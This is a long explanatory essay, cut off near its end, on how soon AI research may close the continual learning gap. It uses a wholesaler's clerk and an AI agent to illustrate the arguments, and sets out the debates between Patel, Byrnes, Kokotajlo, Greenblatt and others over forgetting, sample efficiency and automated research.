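# How soon AI research will close the continual learning gap

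## What the gap is and what "fast enough" means

Continual learning is the ability to improve through experience while keeping what was useful before. People do it all their lives, but today's widely used AI systems do it much less reliably. These systems are built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they already know a great deal. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the best models score above 90% on a test of graduate-level science questions where specialists score around 70%. The continual learning gap is the difference between how well a system does with what it already knows and how well it improves through experience, with people as the standard.

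In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) scored the AI models of that time on separate mental abilities. They gave the models near 0% for long-term memory storage and judged this perhaps the most significant bottleneck to general AI. Researchers disagree about how long the continual learning gap will stay open. Some expect many more years of work, some think language models need a different learning algorithm, some think existing methods are nearly enough, and some expect AI systems to do the remaining research themselves. Part of the disagreement is over evidence, but much of it comes from people using "the gap" and "fast enough" to mean different things.

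### Two new starters

Suppose a building supplies wholesaler takes on an accounts clerk and an AI agent on the same day, both to check suppliers' invoices against what the warehouse received. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as opening files, sending email and changing records.) On the first morning the agent is probably better at the job. It knows bookkeeping and tax rules and can read invoices in most languages, while the clerk is still getting set up.

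The knowledge the agent starts with is stored in its weights, the numbers in a neural network that set how strongly each unit influences the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network behaves usefully. They normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so praising or correcting the agent does not change them.

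The agent gets its information about the firm from its context, the text it can read while it works, which here means its instructions, the invoice and the conversation so far. A context of ordinary size holds about as much as a 300-page book. If the manager explains that one supplier bills by the pallet and the warehouse counts boxes, the agent converts correctly for the rest of the session. Researchers call this in-context learning: doing a task better because of examples or records in the context, with the weights unchanged. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) saw it while drafting an essay with a model. He found the model's first few paragraphs bad, so he rewrote one and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but what it had learned about his style was gone by the end of the session.

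Anything that outlasts the session is kept by the harness, the software around the model that runs its actions and stores its notes, memories and saved procedures. The harness can save a line about pallets tonight and load it into the context tomorrow. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Saved notes work well for the pallet lesson because it fits in a line, but they preserve reasons and judgement less well. Patel describes a coding agent that often undid improvements the two of them had worked out together, because the harness had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reasons for them.

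The clerk keeps a notebook too. By the fourth week she seldom opens it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to train the model further on the firm's own invoices, so that the lesson ends up in the weights. But training a network on something new can wipe out what it learned before, as McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*.

Their best-known experiment, described in French's (1999) review of the following decade's work, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, trained a network on sums. The network first learned the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, until it answered all of them correctly. Then it trained on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none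 correctly. People do not forget this abruptly. In an earlier experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn new partners for the same nonsense syllables, and the volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually.

These networks forget because they keep everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing lets what a network learns from one sum help with others, but it also means that an adjustment for new sums changes weights that the old ones depend on. French describes training as movement across a landscape of possible weight settings, where a short step towards the new answers can go over a cliff for the old ones. Researchers who retrained such networks on the old material found that the networks often recovered it very quickly, so the loss is not always as deep as it looks.

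At the wholesaler, the risk is that an agent retrained on pallet invoices gets worse at tax. Researchers disagree about how serious this is for today's much larger models. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced the risk. He points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage undid what the previous one taught. That is good evidence about training that developers plan and check, on data they choose, but frequent updates from whatever one firm's agent happens to encounter are a harder case.

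### What changes when an agent learns

A single formula covers both the notebook and the weights. It comes from Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, which introduces a test of whether agents build on earlier work across series of professional assignments:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights. The stored state, s, is everything the learner retains outside the weights. For an agent, this means the memories, skills and other records in its harness. The experience, e, consists of records of what the learner did, what happened as a result, and any feedback. The subscript n counts learning updates, and one update may draw on many interactions. U is the update rule, which takes the previous learner and the experience and returns the updated learner.

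In the pallet case, e contains the wrong conversion and the manager's correction. Both parts of the clerk change, if one allows the loose comparison between her brain and a set of weights: she remembers the rule, and she has written it down. For the agent the formula shrinks to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

Most present agents learn by changing their stored state while their weights stay fixed. All 17 combinations of model and harness that Zhao and colleagues tested ran with fixed weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, likewise describes in-context learning and memory features as already in wide use, and changes to the weights after release as a subject of research. The paper sorts systems by what adapts and how long the change lasts, and a single system can combine several forms of adaptation.

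| What adapts | How long the change lasts | The agent at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No time at all | Meets every invoice as if it were the first |
| The context | Until the session ends | Converts pallets correctly until the evening |
| A store outside the model | From session to session | Reads its note about pallets each morning |
| The weights | From session to session | Converts pallets with no note to read |

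If an agent thinks for an hour about a difficult invoice and gets it right but retains nothing afterwards, it has not learned, because neither θ nor s has changed. If the agent improves overnight because its developer has released a new version of the model, θ has changed, but Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count such releases as continual learning, since the system is not adapting by itself to its own experience.

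The definition doesn't require the weights to change. An agent that kept improving at its job through notes alone, without losing anything useful, would be a continual learner. Much of the technical argument is about whether any update rule can achieve this without changing the weights.

### Three meanings of the gap

Subramani and Arike's *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists what counts as continual learning among the underexplored questions. People use "the continual learning gap" to refer to at least three different failures.

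One meaning of the gap is that agents lose information between sessions. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but retain nothing new by the next day. Agents manage with harnesses, much as these patients manage with diaries and whiteboards. In this sense the gap is already narrowing, since a harness that saves the right note and finds it again prevents the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the reliance on very long contexts as a contortion, in which a strong ability covers for a missing one, and warn that it can mislead people about how near general AI is.

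Another kind of gap is failing to get better at a job. This is Patel's complaint. He asks the reader to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives written instructions to the next, who must then play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. The clerk improves because she notices small things, such as which supplier's errors are honest and which discrepancies the manager wants to hear about by phone. An agent might keep a perfect record of the same month and still be no better at checking invoices at the end of it. Zhao and colleagues point out that existing memory tests ask questions about past conversations but do not show whether the next piece of work goes better. On their own test, where later assignments build on earlier ones, the best system completed just under half of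 the levels. Lampinen also sees this as the main remaining weakness. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result, but language models do not yet build on past learning as reliably.

In the most demanding sense, the gap is a failure to build new knowledge. For example, the wholesaler might set its prices by a scheme its founder developed over thirty years, whose terms depend on one another and are not explained in any document. After some months, the clerk understands the scheme well enough to propose a fix. Byrnes (2026), in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that a model with fixed weights could do the equivalent. He imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting the textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model could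 not go beyond the books, because each idea in them makes sense only to a reader who has already absorbed the others. Nobody has run the experiment. One participant replied that a model might write itself explanations simple enough to build on, and that automating AI research may not require learning this deep. Lampinen notes that language models appear to have reached new insights in mathematics, so the dispute must be about the narrower ability to learn a whole set of unfamiliar, interdependent concepts from experience and then extend it.

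Forecasts that seem to conflict often concern different items on this list. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. Patel gave even odds for 2032, but for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His standard would include learning what works for an audience as well as a human video editor does after six months. An agent that never forgets a client's preferences and improves at a modest pace might satisfy Douglas without meeting Patel's standard. Byrnes has a different standard from either of them. When a commenter pointed to a recent method that turns documents directly into small additions to a model's weights, he answered that it was not what he meant by "real" continual learning.

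### Three meanings of "fast enough"

"Fast enough" needs a deadline, and writers on the subject have at least three in mind.

Some people use "fast enough" to mean before AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If an AI must learn on the job before it can take over research, human researchers have to close the gap first, and their pace limits everything that follows. Otherwise, automated research may close the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, took the second view in a June 2025 reply to Patel's essay. He gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028 because he expected AI that outperformed human programmers to speed up the search for it. Ryan Greenblatt,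 another researcher who replied, also thought that full automation of AI research would probably come before AI matched the best people at learning on the job from few examples.

Others worry about a sudden jump. In AI forecasting, an overhang is ability that builds up unused because one part is missing, then comes into use all at once when someone supplies that part. The wholesaler's agent already has more knowledge of law and accounting than any clerk. If it could also learn from a month at work as a clerk does, and every copy shared what each had learned at thousands of firms, the change could be abrupt. Patel expects a large discontinuity in the value of AI models for this reason. On this meaning of "fast enough", closing the gap late is worse than closing it early, because the other abilities keep growing in the meantime and more of them would come into use at once. Two points from the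 same exchange count against a sudden jump. Patel expects companies to release broken early versions long before a finished one, and Greenblatt points out that if learning from few examples takes a great deal of computing power, its effects will spread more slowly.

The remaining deadline comes from short forecasts of general AI. Anyone who expects general AI by 2028, under a definition that includes learning from experience, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, must also expect the gap to close by then. A forecaster who defines general AI by its economic effect may not need the gap to close that soon, but opinions differ on how large an effect AI would have without continual learning. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Transformer, held that models without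 continual learning would still transform the world.

The gap can close in time for one deadline and too late for another. Suppose AI takes over most AI research in the spring of 2028 and by the autumn has produced agents that learn as well as the clerk. That would be too late for human researchers to have closed the gap, and late enough for a large jump, but soon enough for a forecast of general AI by the end of that year to come true.

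### The question of pace

All three deadlines measure research on learning against the growth of AI's other abilities. The record of human research is hard to interpret. By 1990 researchers had proposed remedies for catastrophic forgetting, most of which kept the network's internal patterns from overlapping. French reports that this separation often made networks worse at generalising. In 2016 and 2017 a second wave of researchers tried replaying old examples, protecting important weights and adding new parts to the network. From 2023 researchers gave agents harnesses that stored lessons and reusable skills. People still learn on the job better than machines do, which suggests that the problem is hard. Yet Lampinen says that earlier work concentrated on small networks, and that much of the later reduction in forgetting came from making models bigger, which developers were doing for other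 reasons. Rising capability has therefore closed part of the gap, but it has also made the rest more important to close.

AI's growing share of the research blurs the contrast further. If the clerk and the agent moved from the wholesaler to an AI laboratory, their job would be to find a better U. The agent would still read its notes each morning and have the same weights, but it could run experiments all night, and any improvement it helped find could go into later agents. Its ability would then affect both the size of the gap and how fast research closes it. A forecast therefore has to include research acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs than at some earlier, stated rate. It also has to determine how much of the search an agent can do while it still learns less well than the clerk.

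## The case that closing the gap will take many years

The best-known argument for a long wait comes from Patel (2025), who tried to put language models to work and found that they did not get better at it. He made the argument in June 2025 and extended it that December and again in mid-2026. In November 2026 he gave up his predicted dates but kept his view that the gap is real, so his reasons for that view are worth separating from his reasons for thinking the gap will last.

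### A hundred hours of building tools

By mid-2025 Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small language model tools to help produce his podcast. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained jobs that take in text and produce text, so they ought to suit a language model better than almost any other office work. He rated the models five out of ten, which impressed him, but they didn't improve with practice, and he kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

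Patel's human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing exercises for them, mostly by noticing small things and thinking hard about what the audience responded to. To get similar improvement from a model, a developer would normally use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each part of the job then needs its own practice environment and scoring method. Patel could imagine a smarter model that invented its own practice problems from his general remarks, but he thought this sounded very hard to build and doubted that it would work across different kinds of task.

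Patel gave even odds on 2032 for AI that learns on the job. He would also take an even bet on 2028 for AI that does the narrower task of filing a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices.

Patel's reasoning for 2032 is thin. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, but seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way. He was relying on a sense of how much can happen in seven years, without counting the steps that remain. He had slightly better evidence that simple ideas can take years to work. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, two years after it launched GPT-4, although the idea was simply to reward the model for solving maths and coding problems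 whose answers a program can check. Patel was discussing computer use, but the lesson applies at least as well to learning on the job.

He also expected that if the early dates passed without success, the wait could be much longer. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he didn't think chips, electricity or money could sustain that beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of success in any one year would fall. The slower half of his forecast ran through the 2030s and perhaps into the 2040s.

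### Two replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agreed that nobody had solved the problem but thought Patel greatly overestimated how much it prevented. He argued that even if models stayed at their mid-2025 level, they would transform work, because firms would reorganise around what models can do instead of waiting for one that could fill a job designed for a person. He attributed much of Patel's trouble to too little effort. If one rewritten paragraph teaches a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. If a coding agent keeps undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why it is there. Employers spend years training people, and hardly anyone had yet put as much effort into training an AI worker. Mowshowitz said he was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates.

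These remedies might well have made Patel's tools much better, but each relies on a person to notice what went wrong and decide what the model should see next time. The wholesaler's manager could do the same for the invoice agent by rewriting its instructions every Friday. The firm might get excellent value from this, so Zvi can be right about the economic effect, but the gap would stay open because the manager would be doing most of the learning.

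Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment Zvi reprinted, agreed with nearly all of Patel's essay and called continual learning their "only serious disagreement". He treated the AI that does taxes as roughly equivalent to the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, which he expected in early 2028. He expected research to speed up after that, so he gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028. He expected the first solution to be clumsy. In *AI 2027*, developers first retrain the model every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real jobs, and they replace this routine with something better months later.

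Kokotajlo disputed the speed of research, while Ryan Greenblatt, in another comment, questioned the diagnosis. He thought people learn on the job largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, models differ from people in degree. Their judgements of their own work are less reliable once they are trained to satisfy those judgements, and they learn less from each attempt. Models were improving at both. If he is right, researchers can measure how quickly the gap is shrinking, which would give a better basis for predicting a date than Patel's comparison with GPT-1.

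### Why laboratories train skills in one by one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found a new kind of evidence in how AI companies spend their money. A supply chain of firms was building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel called this "pre-baking" and argued that it is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, general AI is not close, since people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they may one day use.

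A dinner conversation made the point clearer to Patel. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable, which is that she can learn a task from an explanation or her own mistakes and then generalise, without a special training programme. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and next week she will have another small task specific to that laboratory. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved.

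One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools but thought it underrated how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The accounts clerk's first month supports his view, since central training would be worthwhile for bookkeeping but not for the founder's pricing scheme.

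The spending is weaker evidence than Patel claimed. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years could still earn a lot from Excel skills in the meantime. Practice in thousands of different environments might also teach a model a general ability to pick up new tasks. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar jobs faster once they are in use, without further training. If they do, pre-baking skills is a way to build the human-like learner, though Patel thought it ruled that out.

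He most harshly criticized the idea that companies could train AI in narrow skills first, use those skills to automate AI research, and leave the automated researchers to work out how learning should be done. He wrote that people have worked on that problem for most of a century, and that it was "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. A reader replied beneath the essay that the agents would only have to speed up ordinary research. The reader argued that if AI writes nearly all the code and helps to analyse the experiments, a problem that looks 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace might take one to three.

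Patel expected progress to be gradual. He compared it to in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 made famous in 2020 by showing that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context. GPT-3 did not solve in-context learning, and developers were still improving it five years later. Patel predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning, that it would count as real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That would put human-level learning between about 2031 and 2036, a range that includes his earlier estimate. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work.

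### Poor generalisation

Two well-known researchers supported Patel's position on his podcast that autumn. One was Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck, as Transformer reported. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he gave as his reason that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", a problem he called fundamental. To generalise is to apply what one has learned to cases that differ from the ones in training. Suppose the wholesaler's agent learns from one correction that a certain supplier bills by the pallet. A clerk given the same correction would then check the units on every supplier's invoice. An agent that generalises poorly might store the correction perfectly, even in its weights, and still misread an invoice from the next supplier, who bills by the crate.

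If Sutskever is right, a safe way of updating weights would close only part of the gap. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, and expected an age of research to follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. That suggests a longer wait, because nobody can schedule a new idea the way they can schedule building a data centre. Byrnes goes further, arguing that language models need a different learning algorithm altogether.

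Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that general AI was still a decade away. He called the remaining problems "tractable" but "still difficult". Continual learning was one of several he listed, since users couldn't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He based his estimate on his engineering experience, and it covered the whole list, so continual learning alone may not take that long. He also assumed that people would do most of the work.

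### The appetite for data

An agent could update its weights every night, forget nothing, and still need ten thousand invoices to learn what a clerk learns from ten. The ability to learn a lot from a little data is called sample efficiency. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubted that language models had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Developers had mostly given them more data, of better quality and on more subjects. Poor sample efficiency would be a second gap, which continual learning alone would not close.

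Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of language. Developers train large language models on trillions, at least 5,000 times as many. People also take in an enormous amount through their senses, which might explain the difference, but Patel answered that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully general intelligences.

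Another explanation is size. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel put leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights). Bigger networks need less data to reach a given standard, so one or two more tenfold increases might be enough. Patel's objection comes from the equation researchers use to predict how a model improves with scale, which in its usual form is

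L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Making the model bigger shrinks A/N^α but doesn't change B/D^β. Suppose the two terms start out equal and β is 0.3, which is close to values researchers have found. If the model were infinitely large, the first term would vanish, and the second could double without raising the loss. The model would then need about a tenth of the original data, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. That saving is useful but far smaller than a five-thousandfold difference. However, the equation describes networks trained by present methods, and a better learning algorithm would have a different equation.

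*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that comparisons of how quickly people and AI systems learn leave out what people have learned beforehand. A teenager who learns to drive in about thirty hours, far fewer than a self-driving car needs, has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. On this view, the thirty hours correspond to fine-tuning, the short, specialised training a model gets after its long general training. One commenter added that people do much worse when researchers alter a task so that prior knowledge no longer helps, and that ordinary algorithms can match people when given comparable knowledge at the start. Another objected that the evidence about algorithms did not come from deep learning, the kind of training that language models use.

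The post explains well why the first trillion tokens might not show that models learn less efficiently than people, but it is less convincing about the learning that comes after. As Patel points out, someone with an education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a model that has finished its general training still needs something like that. This later stage matters most for the continual learning gap, because the clerk and the agent both already have a general education when they start at the wholesaler.

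AI systems might work around the problem without solving it. The reader who answered Patel's December essay imagined AI workers as a single organisation, with tens of thousands of copies collecting experience. Even if each skill took a thousand times more data than a person needs, the organisation could still learn it sooner than a person would. The same reader named war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. The founder's pricing scheme is a more ordinary exception, because only one firm uses it.

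Greenblatt, too, expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with tricks and computing power. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and expected single training runs to use 10²⁷ soon, over three thousand times as many. A method that used both data and computation as efficiently as the best people would therefore produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He concluded that AI research would probably be fully automated before developers found such a method.

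Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that current algorithms would need an impractical amount of data to learn every job in the economy. It proposes that AI systems that are superhuman at AI research would find an algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. Gathering that data might then take only a few months. Patel has compared this plan to a shop that loses money on every sale.

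### Patel's change of mind

In August 2026, Patel still thought that notes could not replace learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated the saxophone comparison and added that even an endless queue of pupils leaving notes would not help.

Three months later, Patel had changed his forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He cited a finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He also cited progress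 in mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

The mathematics bears on Patel's old objection because AI solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, while still lacking a child's ability to learn from experience. Some kinds of discovery therefore don't require that ability. Patel also argued that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding and new theories, and settling a long list of conjectures gives them only some of that. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by testing it.

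Patel still thinks the gap is real. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he observed that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects AIs with narrow skill at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems to be general in the way people are. One critic objected that someone must first turn a vague aim into a score that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested several such scores, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This measures learning from experience, so automated researchers could work on the gap directly. It is much less certain that a method that does well on games would also learn a video editor's job.

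Others were shortening their forecasts in the same weeks. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. In response, Zvi (2026) wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that progress had been faster than even people who expected fast progress had predicted. But in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he thought many people were only now responding to evidence they should have accepted months before, and he worried that some now expected superintelligence in 2027, which he considered only a serious possibility.

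People who still expect closing the gap to take many years now argue less about what models can't learn than about what faster research would achieve. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to produce models of a dramatically different nature.

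In the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo tells Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that he expects AI's need for so much data to "melt away" once AI runs the research. Erdil is less convinced that research would speed up that much. For that to happen, he argues, AI systems would have to keep finding much better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, with each improvement leading to the next over many orders of magnitude. He gives that a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He does expect that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, though it may need far more practice than a person would.

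## The case that language models need a different learning algorithm

Unlike Erdil, who doubts the speed of research, Steven Byrnes questions its direction. He argues that a model with fixed weights can't learn as people do, however much text its context holds. If he is right, longer contexts and better notes will make agents more useful without bringing human-level learning much closer, and a forecaster who extrapolates from these improvements will predict too early a date. Byrnes warns against concluding from this that language models are stupid or that they can't grow into superintelligence.

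### A rule for acting and a rule for changing

Byrnes takes his idea of learning from programs that master games, such as the deep Q network, which learned to play Atari games in 2013. A program of this kind has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later choices are better. In simplified form, the rule for changing a weight is

w ← w + α · δ · g

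Here w is the weight and δ is the error in the network's latest prediction of its future score. The gradient, g, measures how strongly the weight influences that prediction and in which direction. The step size, α, sets how far each correction moves the weight. The network starts with random weights and improves through millions of these corrections, without copying expert play. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in broadly the same way.

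Such learners can acquire whole new ways of understanding a subject and build on what they learned before. Byrnes thinks people who work on language models often overlook this because they worry mainly about lost information. He points out that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old world expert.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Byrnes expects that a data centre full of real geniuses, sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years, would produce new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't expect this of language models whose only means of learning is a longer context.

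### Why an imitator can't copy a learner

Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writers, but Byrnes doubts that imitating people who learn would give a model their ability to learn. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to imitate a deep Q network as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of training. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and have it carry on playing as the deep Q network would. Byrnes expects it to copy the sort of play in its training data, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the deep Q network could.

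An ideal imitator would keep improving, because it would consider every program that could have produced the moves, find the learning algorithm among them and run it. A real transformer has a much smaller range of programs available. It chooses each move with a forward pass, a single run through its layers, and training can only find the forward pass that fits best. The transformer has to work out what another system's θ would be after millions of updates by U, while its own θ stays the same. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to do this is to carry out the updates, and a system that does so is running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

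He concedes that in-context learning can reproduce a few steps of weight updating. He also thinks a model can imitate both a person as they are today and the same person after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning process in between well enough for the imitation to work on a subject nobody has written about.

Some researchers say they have already built imitators that learn, using a technique called algorithm distillation. They train transformers on records of other programs improving at a task, and report that the transformers then improve at tasks themselves. Byrnes suspects that these transformers have only picked up the strategies the other programs ended up with. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video game villain's weak point can beat the villain in five minutes without having learned how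 to learn. Byrnes proposes cutting the records off long before the other programs stop improving, then checking whether the transformer outperforms the best play in them.

One reader offered a paper as a counterexample but later agreed that its graph didn't show one. Another reader trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and the network kept learning successfully to step 100. The network did go beyond its training, but the method only has to keep a few running totals, so the result is weak evidence about learning a profession.

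### A textbook in the context

Byrnes imagines a model that encounters linear algebra only in textbooks placed in its context. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To understand eigenvectors, a model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. An ordinary model already has these concepts in its weights, but the imagined one would have to build each on the last as it read, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. He thinks notes wouldn't help, because they would only add text to the context, and the model would read it with the same weights as before, whereas a student who rereads her notes after a month does so with a changed brain.

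One commenter answered that writing lets a model get around the limit set by its number of layers. Each word it writes becomes input to its first layer, so a model that reasons at length can take far more sequential steps than it has layers. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes replied that this amounts to writing a better textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single forward pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra. The commenter still thought such an explanation might exist for some model in the near future.

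Other readers blamed the transformer's design more than imitation. A network that carried a large, changing memory forward as it read might avoid the problem. Designs such as Titans and Hope, which change some of their weights during use, are attempts at something similar. Byrnes accepts that a large enough memory could in principle serve the same purpose as weights, but he doubts that training would ever produce a good rule for updating it.

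Byrnes's argument shows why learning from context should get harder as the number of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas grows, but not where the limit lies. The founder's pricing scheme at the wholesaler may have a dozen terms that depend on one another, but they are made of familiar things such as discounts and credit, so the scheme is much easier to learn than linear algebra would be. Even the experiment Byrnes proposes might not settle the matter. Removing linear algebra and everything that depends on it would also remove much of modern physics, statistics and computing, so the model might fail simply because it was weaker overall.

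### Reinforcement and retraining

Another commenter pointed out that AI companies no longer train models by imitation alone, and Byrnes agreed that he had conflated several of his beliefs. His broader belief is that no training process that ends with fixed weights, including reinforcement learning, can produce a model that learns the way one with changing weights does.

Byrnes's critics reply that practice tasks are getting longer, and that a model scores better on a long task if it learns along the way, so training should favour models that do. One critic cited software jobs that take a person eight hours and involve navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes doesn't accept that a model has to learn anything to do such a job. It may have seen two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read without sleeping, and he argues that someone who had read that much could manage by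 recombining what they knew. He may be right, but this could explain almost any success. To test the explanation, researchers need tasks whose essential material can't have been in the training data, such as a firm's private rules.

A more promising reply is to let the weights change. A model could work for a while, software could select the useful results, and the model could be trained on them before the cycle repeats. Byrnes grants that this would be real continual learning, because it includes a rule for permanent updates, but he doubts that it would get far. He predicts that a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights.

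Early results are mixed. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this general kind, in which a model shown a demonstration acts as its own teacher. In *Denser ≠ Better*, a related method caused more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance sometimes collapsed.

Byrnes's concession about retraining matters more for forecasting a date than his argument about context, because if retraining works, the missing algorithm could be a modest addition to methods companies already use. One reader had long argued, as Byrnes does, that context can't replace weight updates, but admitted that acting on this view had made their predictions worse. They now leaned towards betting that occasional, slightly cleverer fine-tuning would be enough.

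### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false, as Monash Lens describes in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture is about maps F that turn n complex numbers into n others using polynomials. The conjecture was that if the determinant of F's table of derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, then F as a whole can be reversed by another polynomial map. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that this condition on the determinant is equivalent to F being reversible close to any point.

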